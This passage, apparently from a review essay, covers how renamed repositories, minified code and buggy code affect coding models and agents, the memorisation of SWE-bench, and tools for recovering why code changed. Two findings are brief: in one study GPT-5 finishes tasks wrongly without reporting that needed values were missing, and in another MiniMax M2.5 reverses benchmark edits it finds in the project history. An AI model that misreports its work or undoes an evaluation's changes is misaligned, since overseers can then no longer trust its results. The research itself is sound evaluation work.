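The researchers also couldn't rule out memorisation, because the challenges and their source code were public before some of the models finished training, although the marking scheme and the participants' explanations were not. Two small challenges are a narrow basis for conclusions about real software, though 39 of the 48 participants thought them representative.

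### Solving a challenge and knowing what a program is for

The results for agents look far better than those for naming, but the tasks differ, as well as the models and tools. A challenge has a stated goal, and the agents received its description at the start. The seven points cover things an analyst can check against the code, such as how the protocol works and where the weaknesses are, whereas a function's name depends on what its developer had in mind.

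To solve RPC, an agent has to discover that the passwords depend on the time. This is a fact about the program's behaviour, so the agent can solve the challenge without learning much about intent. The challenge's author put that weakness there on purpose, but in a commercial product the same compiled code could come from a beginner's mistake or a deliberate back door. An analyst would need other evidence to tell which, such as an earlier version of the program or a message between its developers.

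A function's purpose can also be clear from the whole program but not from the function alone. Shang and colleagues asked ChatGPT about a function originally named `getRemovableDisk` in a stripped copy of a Windows virus. The function finds the drive letter of a newly connected disk so that the virus can spread to it. ChatGPT's suggested names included `FindAvailableDriveLetter` and `GetUnusedDriveLetter`, which imply a routine search for a free letter. After the researchers pointed it to a function that `getRemovableDisk` calls, ChatGPT correctly explained that the result was the letter of a newly added drive. That explanation would fit a backup program equally well, so it doesn't reveal that the function helps a virus spread.

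## Coding agents in repositories with changed names

A coding agent can use the rest of a repository to interpret a function. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next command. An agent that came across `b*(1-c)` could search for calls to the function containing it, find `a(t.price,t.discountRate)` in another file and run the code on a few values. This should reduce the effect of renaming.

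But searching can't recover evidence that no longer exists. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that depended on eight arbitrary values stored in separate files, then removed some or all of them. The agents' test pass rate fell by almost exactly the share of tests that depended on the missing values, however many tokens they used. When all eight were missing, a Claude Opus model reported the problem in every trial. GPT-5, running in Codex CLI, never reported it and completed the task incorrectly each time.

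### Changing a repository without changing its behaviour

The most thorough renaming experiment on agents comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Their tool, SchrodingerRepo, changes how a repository looks to an agent but not what the code does. They applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django. For each issue, the agent receives the description and the code from before the developers fixed it. Hidden tests then check that the agent's edit solves the problem and that everything else still works (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

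SchrodingerRepo makes four kinds of change, separately or together. In the first, a language model rewords the issue, a second model checks that no requirement was lost, and an engineer reviews the result.

For the second change, the tool renames the repository's own classes, functions, variables and files, but leaves Python's built-in names and outside libraries alone. It splits each name into words and replaces each word in the same way everywhere. Django's `QuerySet`, which represents a set of database records, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and other names containing `Query` get `Ledger` as well. The files on disk keep their original names. A translator changes the names in whatever the agent reads, then converts the agent's commands back before they run.

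The third change reorders functions and classes within a file, except where one definition has to come before another. In the fourth change, an AI agent rewrites code near the bug in a different form. Chen and colleagues kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers also inspected 100 examples of each kind of change.

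The table shows the percentage of issues each model solved and the average number of actions it took per issue before and after all four changes.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Code reordered | Code rewritten | All four | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 | 20.5 → 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 | 11.3 → 19.8 |
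| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 46.2 → 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 42.3 | 51.0 → 92.4 |

All four changes together lowered success by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming lowered it more than any other single change, and for DeepSeek-v4-Flash it accounted for the whole drop. But the comparison is biased towards finding a larger effect from renaming, because the researchers changed names across the whole repository but, to save computing time, reordered and rewrote only code that the developers' fix had changed.

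Gemini's drop of 14.4 points isn't comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of memorisation, where one would expect the largest effect. They also say they averaged three runs with different new names, but every score for the other three models corresponds to a whole number of issues out of 500, as a single run would give.

GPT 5.1 dates from autumn 2025 and the other three from 2026, but those three are smaller, cheaper models. GPT 5.1's starting score is also surprisingly low, since the older GPT-5 solved 65.0% of the issues with the same agent software in *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues used default settings, which may have limited how much GPT 5.1 reasoned. Larger models that reason for longer might lose less of their score when names are changed, or they might just spend more effort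 navigating the repository.

### Finding the right place

Most of the agents' extra actions went into finding and understanding code. Exploration (moving between folders, searching, reading and running small experiments) made up 81.6% of the extra actions for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The rest were editing and testing.

GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched. DeepSeek-v4-Flash relied more on short experiments, which made up 31.4% of its extra actions. It also explored the most and lost the fewest points, so exploration may have made up for some of the missing names. But with so few models, something else about DeepSeek-v4-Flash could explain its smaller loss.

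On one Django issue, the agent took 217 actions in the repository with changed names, compared with 37 in the original, but submitted the same fix. Django creates a method such as `get_status_display` for certain fields, and the bug was that this method overwrote one of the same name that the developer had written. With the original names, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in `django/db/models/` and found the right file at once. In the changed repository, the method pattern was `render_%s_label`, and the file was in `storage_engine/object_models/entries`. There, the agent listed folders, searched code and tests, read the surrounding logic and set up a small reproduction of the bug.

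Renaming also affected agents that only had to answer questions. On 144 questions about three other projects from a collection called SWE-QA, all four changes together lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 65.7, and renaming alone lowered it to 66.4. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score fell only from 73.0 to 72.4, but the model took 43% more actions. Chen and colleagues report only overall scores, so it isn't clear whether scores fell more on questions about purpose than on questions about behaviour.

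### Issues newer than the model

Changed names could make the agents' work harder. The agents may have remembered the original repositories from training and not recognised the renamed versions. Or the new names may have been less informative, which would slow down even a reader who had never seen the project.

To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues created after its release, whose fixes it could not have memorised. If the changes made the tasks themselves harder, its success rate should have fallen here too. The success rate stayed at 17.27%, while the model took 8% more actions and used 22% more input tokens.

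Chen and colleagues conclude that the changes mainly remove familiar clues and don't make the tasks harder. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because 17.27% of 110 issues is only 19 solved. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss here would be four or five fewer solved issues, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. Chen and colleagues didn't run this control on the other models.

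The number of actions may be better evidence. It rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer issues, perhaps because the agent had to explore those projects anyway. On the original code, the agent took 15.8 actions per newer issue and 11.3 per SWE-bench Verified issue. The researchers also noticed that the cost rose more in old, widely used projects, which a model is more likely to know. A new issue can come from such a project, so using newer issues rules out memory of the fix but not of the repository.

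### What the models remembered

Chen and colleagues also tested the models' memory directly, without giving them access to the repository. Human experts split each issue description into pieces, from general to specific, and revealed them one at a time along with the task's ID. After each round, they checked whether the model had produced correct details that weren't yet in the prompt. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the issues, and recalled parts of the fix or its tests on more than 18%.

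The 65% includes weaker signs, such as naming the right file or function, which a model might also do from general knowledge of the project. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) measured this more closely by giving ten OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025 only the issue text and the project's name, and asking which file needed to change. The models named the right file for 60% to 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, 50% to 68% of more recent issues from the same projects, and at most 53% of issues from seven other popular projects.

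If the models had memorised only the benchmark's own issues, they should have done much worse on the recent ones. They seem to have also learned about the projects themselves, including which file handles what. Most of the recent issues came after the original benchmark but not necessarily after the models' training, so the training data may also include some of the fixes for those issues.

Larger models have also memorized some fixes in detail. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django fix from a fragment of the issue description, and that Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another task's description and fix from its ID alone. OpenAI found these cases by using GPT-5, which had access to the answers, to prompt each model for up to 15 turns. The cases show that the models had memorized the fixes, but not how often they rely on them in ordinary work.

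Memory can help an agent pass a task's tests even when it wouldn't help a developer understand the code. Some hidden tests require a name that the issue never mentions. One Django task needs a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django added it in about version 4.1. An agent that doesn't recognise Django under its new names might write a sensible fix but fail because it gave the parameter a different name. Some of the drop in SchrodingerRepo may come from tasks like this, where the agent understood the problem but couldn't guess the name the developers chose.

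Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated how much memorised fixes inflate scores. They counted an issue as contaminated if a model could complete distinctive snippets from its repository and the fix was still in the code when the model's training data ended. Without those issues, the success rates of most leading entries fell by more than a fifth on tasks of medium difficulty. The reduction shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. The remaining issues may differ in other ways, but the trend suggests that newer models depend less on remembered fixes. They may still benefit from knowing a project's layout and vocabulary, which SchrodingerRepo disrupts.

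### Familiar names and informative names

Replacing `QuerySet` with `LedgerSuite` hides a name that the model has probably seen thousands of times. It also removes an accurate description of the class and adds a misleading one, since ledgers are accounting records. Any of these effects could make the agent slower or less successful.

Other replacements kept more of the original meaning. A newcomer would learn about as much from `storage_engine/object_models/entries` as from `db/models/fields`, yet the agent needed almost six times as many actions in the renamed repository. Familiarity probably mattered more than meaning, at least for that issue, which the researchers chose as an illustration. Chen and colleagues didn't try replacing every name with an accurate synonym, such as `LookupCollection` for `QuerySet`, which would be a fairer test.

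Mohammadi and colleagues give a clearer example of names helping models recall their training. They asked models from seven families to update code for a new version of Pydantic, a Python library that checks data. The models had no tools or access to the files. With the original names, 32 of 36 trials passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After the researchers renamed the library's functions and classes, 66 of 70 trials passed the same 24. The models could apply what they had learned about Pydantic's rules only when they recognised the library.

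The models sometimes used the names they remembered instead of the new ones. In a further 52 trials, Mohammadi and colleagues renamed only some of the library's symbols. The models used the new names correctly for 30% of the renamed symbols when there were five and 18% when there were ten. They often mixed old and new names in the same file.

Models could also work from information in context instead of from memory. No model completed a similar update for four invented libraries when it had only the task description. When the prompt included the rules and the source files, 299 of 300 trials met at least nine of the twelve requirements. An agent can look up such rules itself if they are in the repository, but agents did this with renamed Pydantic code in only six runs, too few to be useful. Claude succeeded in none of its three runs and Codex in two of its three.

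### Repositories that keep most of their names

If names matter as much as SchrodingerRepo suggests, agents should cope better with changes that keep class, function and file names the same. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made such changes in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, renaming local variables, restructuring loops and conditions, splitting strings and adding dead code. Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models from 2026 or shortly before attempted 54 issues 20 times on the original code and 20 times on changed versions, using two kinds of agent software.

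Success fell by at most 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in only six of the 16 combinations of model, software and benchmark. With the agent software that Chen and colleagues used, the average loss on SWE-bench Verified was 1.25 points, compared with 6.0 to 7.4 points for renaming in SchrodingerRepo. That fits the idea that repository-wide names matter more than local style, but the models and issues differed between the studies, and the changes targeted only about 7% of the source lines. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 found the changes in the project's history and reversed them before fixing the bug.

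RepoMirage shows that agents can also have trouble navigating a repository when most names stay the same. Li and colleagues renamed the file that needed fixing, put near-copies beside it, sent its imports through chains of extra files and moved its constants elsewhere. The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 75.2% to 63.2%. The agents opened an average of 13.2 files, up from 4.8. Agents normally open very few files. For example, GPT-5 looked at only one file in 53.8% of the issues it solved.

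This drop isn't necessarily due to memory, because decoy files would also confuse someone who had never seen the repository. On a harder set of tasks in the same repositories, a short description of the general tricks, without the answers, raised GPT-5's success at repairing broken import chains from 11% to 82%. The agent could evidently reach the files it needed but hadn't worked out how they fitted together.

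An agent in a fully minified repository would face a different problem from any of these. SchrodingerRepo replaces names with ordinary words, which can still help or mislead, and it doesn't delete comments. *NameTrap* (2026) reports that random new names led coding agents to write insecure code more often than neutral names did. The agents in SchrodingerRepo also had an issue description that stated the intended behaviour, so they had to find and change the code responsible but didn't have to work out that it was wrong.

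## Tests that models write from faulty code

A model that writes tests for existing code often has no description of the intended behaviour, unlike the agents in renamed repositories, and has to work out the correct results from the code itself. If the code contains a bug, a summary can leave unclear whether it describes what the code does or what the developer meant, but a test has to state a definite expected result. Tests written from faulty code therefore show most clearly whether a model treats the code as its own specification or infers what the developer wanted.

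### How a boundary error becomes the expected result

Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery, but orders of 50 or more go free. The developer types `>` instead of `>=`:

```js
function deliveryCharge(total) {
  const minForFreeDelivery = 50;
  return total > minForFreeDelivery ? 0 : 5;
}
```

Delivery of an order of exactly 50 should be free, but this function charges 5. A model that takes its expected results from the code might write these tests:

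```js
expect(deliveryCharge(20)).toBe(5);
expect(deliveryCharge(80)).toBe(0);
expect(deliveryCharge(50)).toBe(5);
```

The tests for 20 and 80 are right but would pass with either operator, so they can't detect the bug. The test for 50 asserts the buggy result, so it passes now and will fail once someone corrects the operator. That person then has to work out whether the new code or the old test is wrong.

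The name `minForFreeDelivery` suggests that an order equal to the minimum qualifies. A model that used this clue would expect 0 for an order of 50, so its test would fail and expose the bug. As with the mistaken plus sign in the discount function, the evidence is a mismatch between a name and an operation. Many generated tests never check the boundary. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* that models, like people, mostly test normal inputs and not unusual ones.

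### Judging whether an assertion is right

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, first posted in October 2024 and since revised) examines whether models follow the actual or the intended behaviour of code from 24 Java repositories. Four models, all from 2024 or earlier, read code and a test, then judged whether the test's assertion (the line that states the expected result) was correct. A tool created the faulty code by making small changes, such as replacing `size > 0` with `size > 1`. The table shows how often each model judged correctly when its prompt included the whole class and the method's documentation.

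| Model | Correct code, correct assertion | Faulty code, correct assertion | Correct code, wrong assertion | Faulty code, wrong assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% | 62.5% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 46.6% | 66.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% | 81.1% | 96.1% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% | 48.4% | 77.0% |

The two columns with correct assertions show that models were 7 to 16 points less likely to accept an assertion that matched the developer's intent when the code was faulty. In one case, a model rejected the correct result, the largest integer Java can store, because the method "is expected to return -2", which is what the faulty code returned.

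The high scores for wrong assertions are weaker evidence. A model that rejected everything would score 100% on them, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected more than half of the correct assertions even when the code was correct. Some rejections had nothing to do with the expected result; in two examples, the stated reason was that the assertion checked too little. Many of the wrong assertions probably didn't match the faulty code either, so a model could reject them without choosing between the code's behaviour and the developer's intent.

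Konstantinou and colleagues show that the code influences models, but their conclusion that models mostly follow its actual behaviour is too strong. A model that always followed the code, and traced it correctly, would have rejected every correct assertion when the code was faulty. GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, accepted 92.5% of correct assertions when the code was correct and 65.4% when it was faulty. It may have inferred the intended behaviour from the names and documentation, or it may have missed a one-character change, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Warning GPT-4o mini that the code might be buggy made little difference.

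The researchers also tested the effect of names by changing test names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` to `test0`, and variable names such as `path` to `var0`, in 1,000 tests written by developers. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell 15.4 points, from 62.5% to 47.1%, the largest drop in the study, while Codestral's fell from 88.6% to 84.9%. The names in the code under test stayed the same. A name like `shouldThrowForExistingPath` also practically states the expected result, so losing it should reduce accuracy more than losing an ordinary variable name.

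### Writing tests after the code

When models wrote assertions in the same study, they were given only correct code, so the results couldn't show whether they would copy a bug. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, July 2026), a follow-up, tests this with faulty code. Five models attempted problems from three collections of Python exercises, and the researchers kept wrong solutions that failed no more than half of the reference tests. If a problem had several such solutions, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests. The models, released between December 2024 and 2026, were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

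The models then wrote tests for these faulty programs. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in a conversation that presented the faulty code as the model's own earlier output.

In that conversation, the model still had the description. Including the description with the code in a fresh prompt also made little difference. Models given both detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than models given just the code, and 13.2 points fewer than models given just the description. On one collection, even models given deliberately vague descriptions and no code did 11 to 14 points better than models given the original description and the code. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close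 the gap.

The harm seems to come more from the expected results than from the choice of inputs. Tests written from the description alone were often the least likely to use an input on which the faulty and correct programs differed, yet they detected the most faults. In the delivery example, the other tests would try an order of 50 at least as often but would be more likely to expect a charge of 5. Coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, doesn't depend on the result a test expects, and it was similar with and without the code.

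The detection rates themselves are not typical, because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. Models also introduced these faults when writing code from the same descriptions. A model that misreads a description when writing code may misread it again when writing tests, even in a new conversation.

### Real bugs in Java projects

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found the same effect with real bugs. Eleven models from late 2024 and 2025 wrote tests for 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of bugs that developers had fixed in open-source Java projects. When given the faulty method, the models wrote tests that passed on the faulty version and failed on the fixed one 3.84% of the time, compared with 0.46% when given the fixed method. The share of tests that would catch the bug was 2.98% with the faulty method and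 8.51% with the fixed one.

These percentages are small because most tests use inputs that the bug doesn't affect. On average, 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the fixed code. Zhao and colleagues therefore criticise an earlier paper, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), for counting every test that passed on faulty code as an error caused by that code. That would include the harmless delivery tests for 20 and 80.

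Models with extended reasoning wrote misled tests more often than those without it (4.61% against 2.94%). The models that wrote the most bug-catching tests from fixed code also tended to write the most misled tests from faulty code. This may be because better tracing helps a model copy whatever the code does, including its mistakes. If so, a newer model won't necessarily do better here just because it reads code more accurately, since it would also have to check whether the code is correct.

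### Regression tests for real pull requests

Regression tests check that later changes to a program don't accidentally break what it does now. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis examined what happens if the current behaviour is wrong. They took 145 accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and generated 60,780 faulty versions of the changed code. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it but a model shown both the correct and the faulty code could write a test that detected it.

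Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, then wrote a regression test for each remaining fault. It saw the code from before the pull request, the faulty new code and the differences between them, but never the correct new code. It had up to six turns to run and revise each test until the test passed and covered the changed lines. The researchers sorted the results into four classes.

| Class of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
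|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The delivery test that expects a charge of 5 for an order of 50 would be fault-enforcing, and the tests for 20 and 80 would be weak. In an example from SciPy, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error, and the generated test expected that error. A developer would probably find it odd for a function to fail with its own defaults, so the failure was a clue that something was wrong.

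The gap between fault-enforcing and fault-revealing tests is partly due to how tools of this kind select tests. They accept a test only if it passes on the code they are given, and a test that passes on faulty code can't reveal the fault. The fault-revealing tests in the table still failed when the model ran out of turns, so an ordinary tool would have discarded them. The model may also have written the right expected result in an early draft and changed it to make the test pass. The experiment therefore measures the whole procedure and can't show how often the model interpreted the faulty behaviour as intended.

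Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 pairs of faults and fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests. By the end of the period studied, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault, depending on the project. Almost all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. This persistence is not very surprising, since the researchers put the same fault back into each later version, and a test keeps its expected result until someone edits it. It is more worrying that the projects' own tests rarely contradicted the generated ones, later catching 36% of these faults in SciPy but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

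In a further simulation, faults from successive pull requests built up in one codebase. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of them. The projects' own tests caught 14% to 30% of the faults individually. The faults were artificial, and some were unrealistically obvious, so the rates for real mistakes could be quite different.

Meta uses the opposite rule for some of its generated tests. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes tests that should fail on a proposed change and pass on the code before it, so a failure is a warning instead of a reason to discard the test. But this treats the old code as the specification. If the faulty delivery function were already in use, a test that expected a charge of 5 would pass on it and flag the correction as a possible bug.

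### Tests written from requirements

A model can't copy a bug from code it never sees. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) tried withholding the code for ten Defects4J bugs from one Java library. They read each fix, described the intended behaviour in everyday language, and gave five models from 2023 to 2025 that description, the class name and the method's signature. Each model wrote a small program to calculate the expected results.

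On average, DeepSeek V3's expected results matched a reference based on the requirement in 88.9% of cases and the library's own behaviour in 85.9%. Three of the other four models also matched the requirement-based reference more often. All five models had F1 scores of at least 0.80 out of 1 on a bug involving a boundary check of whether an end position was less than or equal to a start position. None scored above 0.55 on a bug that depended on counting digits to choose a type of number.

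Ten bugs are enough to show that the approach is possible, but not how well it works in general. If a method succeeded on eight bugs out of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, even if the ten were a random sample, and these ten all came from a single library. The researchers wrote each requirement after reading the fix, so it described exactly the behaviour the developers had originally got wrong. Real requirements often leave that behaviour out. The researchers also didn't give the same models the faulty code for comparison, and they call the study a pilot.

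A larger body of evidence suggests that a good description isn't enough. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that tests detected at most about 30% of faults in model-written programs, even when the models had a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults. This result and the 25% that Konstantinou and colleagues found for tests written from descriptions suggest that copying the code is only one reason generated tests miss bugs.

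### When models notice the bug

Models sometimes infer the intended behaviour from faulty code. One bug that Zhao and colleagues studied is in `StringUtils.equals`, a Java method that should tell whether two pieces of text have the same contents. The faulty version returned false if the two were different kinds of text object, even if both contained "abc". A model that saw this code wrote a test that expected false. The researchers then had the model describe the method's purpose, removed the code and asked for tests based on the description. This time the test expected true. The method's name and its inputs, which could be any kind of text object, were enough for the model to describe the right behaviour.

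The table shows how many of the 318 methods had at least one bug-catching test, averaged over the models.

| What the model saw when it wrote tests | Methods with a bug-catching test |
|---|---|
| Faulty code | 45 |
| Faulty code and an instruction to look for bugs first | 54 |
| Only the method's signature and its surroundings | 55 |
| A description the model had written from the faulty code | 73 |
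| The same, with an instruction to look for bugs while writing the description | 87 |

Hiding the method's code raised the number from 45 to 55, which suggests that the method's name and surroundings were often better evidence of intent than the code itself. But many of the resulting tests were wrong guesses. Only 57% passed on either the faulty or the fixed version, compared with 81% of the tests written from an ordinary description.

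Two people checked the descriptions that two of the models wrote when told to look for bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the corrected behaviour for 62% of the methods and Qwen3-Coder-Plus for 47%, while 15% and 21% of their descriptions, respectively, still contained the bug. These models could often recognise the intended behaviour, but seeing the code while they wrote tests tended to make them test for what it actually did. Some of their success may come from memorisation, because the bugs and their fixes had been public for years.

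Conventions also help models infer intent. Another faulty method inserted a tooltip's text into a web page without escaping it, that is, without converting characters that a browser could mistake for code. Web developers routinely escape such text, and when told to look for missing safeguards, the model included escaping in its description, and its tests then caught the bug.

One rule that applies to many programs is that decoding an encoded message should return the original. The agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) looks for rules like this, which should hold for any input. It can test the decoding rule without knowing the correct encoding of any particular message. No such general rule would reveal that a shop had set its free-delivery threshold to 60 instead of 50.

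Models can also make mistakes when they expect code to follow convention. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) tested models on programs whose behaviour had been deliberately altered. According to a summary by Charoosaei and colleagues, many of the generated tests still matched the original behaviour. Such tests are useful if the change was a mistake, but wrong if the developer intended it. When Zhao and colleagues told models to look for bugs while writing descriptions, the share of tests that failed on both versions also rose, from about 16% to 18%.

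### What minification would take away

All these studies used readable code, so applying their findings to minified code is an inference. The closest evidence comes from *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that models often did worse at turning bug reports into tests after the researchers renamed the relevant methods. The models may have done better with the original names partly because they remembered the projects from training.

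The effect of minification would depend on where the clue to the developer's intent was. In the tooltip method, part of the clue is the string ` title="`, which ordinary minification keeps, so a model could still see that the code was building part of a web page and didn't escape the text. For `StringUtils.equals`, an obfuscator that renamed the method would remove the clearest statement of what it should do, although the names of Java's own text types would survive. To apply a rule about encoding and decoding, the model must recognise that two functions belong together, which is much harder if they are called `a` and `b`. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) directs a testing agent to public functions with substantial documentation and tells it to check a function's callers. Minification would delete the documentation but leave the calls.

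The delivery function would lose its only clue to the boundary error. With Terser's usual settings, it could become:

```js
function deliveryCharge(e){return e>50?0:5}
```

The function's name still shows its purpose, but the word "min" is gone, and a shop could just as well offer free delivery only on orders above 50. A model would have no good reason to write a test that expects 0 for an order of exactly 50, unless a message such as "Free delivery from 50" remained elsewhere on the page.

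## Studies of where the reasons for code are recorded

A test for the delivery function can record that an order of exactly 50 qualifies for free delivery, but not why the shop chose 50. Naur thought programmers carry much of this knowledge in their heads. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined how much of it they write down, and where, in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*.

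The researchers took 63 commits (saved sets of changes) from five widely used open-source Java projects. For each, they collected the commit message, the comments in the changed code, and any linked issues, pull requests and code reviews. Two people read 2,602 sentences and marked the 253 that expressed at least one of nine components of rationale. The components came from an earlier study of what developers want to know about a change. The table shows the three most common.

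| Component | Meaning | Commits | Where most of the sentences were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the change should achieve | 61 of 63 | Commit messages (47%), pull requests (42%) |
| Need | Why the change was necessary | 34 of 63 | Issues (45%), pull requests (33%) |
| Alternatives | Solutions that developers discussed but didn't use | 9 of 63 | Issues (60%), pull requests (25%) |

Four other components, such as side effects and evidence that the change worked, each appeared for at most four commits. Constraints and dependencies never appeared.

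A "goal" in this sense is often just a description of the change, so the need is closer to what a reader means by "why". The documents didn't state a need for 29 of the 63 commits, and only ten commit messages stated one.

Sun and colleagues grouped the inline comments in each changed file into one set, and found reasons for the change in only three of 68 sets. They found reasons in three of 57 sets of class documentation. Most of the reasons were never in the code, so minification would have deleted few of them. But the annotators were looking for reasons for one particular change, so a comment explaining older code didn't count. They also had no access to chats or meetings, where developers may have discussed some of the missing needs.

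In one commit, the developers of OkHttp, a library for sending web requests, removed support for ALPN, which lets an app tell a server which protocols it can use. The commit message, "Dropping ALPN support", gives no reason. A comment on the class mentions a concurrency bug in Android 4.4. According to two linked issues, one ALPN function wasn't safe to call from several threads at once and could crash the app. In one of the issues, developers discussed workarounds to use until a permanent Android fix became widely available.

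Someone comparing the two versions without these documents could see that ALPN had been removed, but might guess that it was obsolete or unused. Someone with only the new version, compiled and without comments, might not realise that OkHttp had ever supported it.

### Gathering reasons with Argus

Sun and colleagues built a tool called Argus to collect scattered reasons like these. It follows issue numbers, links and commit identifiers to find related documents, then splits their text into sentences. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, labels each sentence as a goal, a need, an alternative or none of these. The model labels each sentence three times, and Argus keeps any label given at least twice. The model then summarises the sentences for each component.

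On 50 commits, Argus found 93.2% of the relevant sentences (its recall), but only 51.4% of the labels it assigned were correct (its precision). Precision was 76.6% for goals, 39.2% for needs and 15.4% for alternatives. Argus found eight of the ten sentences about alternatives, but it also wrongly labelled 44 other sentences as alternatives.

Many of these sentences described a problem or a suggestion that had nothing to do with the change. In one of the OkHttp issues, for example, someone proposed a workaround, which Argus labelled as an alternative. According to the reply, the app already contained that workaround, so it couldn't have been an alternative to the change. Such mistakes carried over into the summaries. Argus supplied a need that the annotators hadn't found in 9 of 33 cases, and alternatives they hadn't found in 9 of 14.

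With the same prompt, the newer models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did no better than o4-mini. Their precision was 42.3% and 29.4%, and their recall was about the same as o4-mini's. But the researchers had developed that prompt on o4-mini, and GPT-5.2's precision rose to 52.4% after they adapted it. The correct label is also sometimes debatable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the two annotators was 0.58 in the first round and rose to 0.79 as they refined their rules.

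Twelve Java programmers then rated Argus's summaries of 18 commits. In 29 of 35 ratings, they agreed that the summary helped them understand the reason for the change, and in 30 they agreed that it could save effort. These ratings show that the programmers liked the summaries. They don't show that the programmers understood more or worked faster, because nobody tested their understanding and there was no comparison group. The programmers saw the commit message and the code change but not the issues or pull requests, so they often couldn't check whether a stated need was real. Three asked for links to the sources.

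### Plausible reasons and actual reasons

If nobody recorded a reason, a model can only suggest one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, tested how well such suggestions match the reasons people give. They collected 100 software architecture decisions from discussions on GitHub and Stack Overflow. They then gave five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, each problem and decision without the reasons. The discussions were newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

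The researchers compared a direct request, a prompt that asked for advantages and disadvantages step by step, and a team of five AI agents that could search the web. The table gives averages for the five models.

| Method | Experts' reasons that the models also gave | Models' reasons that matched an expert's | Models' reasons that were valid but unmentioned | Models' reasons that were misleading |
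|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 62.7% | 27.4% | 64.5% | 3.2% |
| Step by step | 68.4% | 23.7% | 69.4% | 2.3% |
| Team of agents | 71.5% | 26.7% | 67.6% | 1.6% |

The remaining 4% to 5% were too vague to judge. The models gave about five reasons per decision and the experts about two, so most of the models' reasons couldn't have matched an expert's.

Zhou and colleagues labelled a reason "insightful" if an expert had also given it, and "helpful" if it was correct but no expert had mentioned it. They point out that a decision usually has no single definitive rationale. A helpful reason may be as useful as an insightful one to an architect weighing a decision, but it may be the wrong answer for someone trying to find out why a developer made that decision, because even a good argument may not have influenced the developer.

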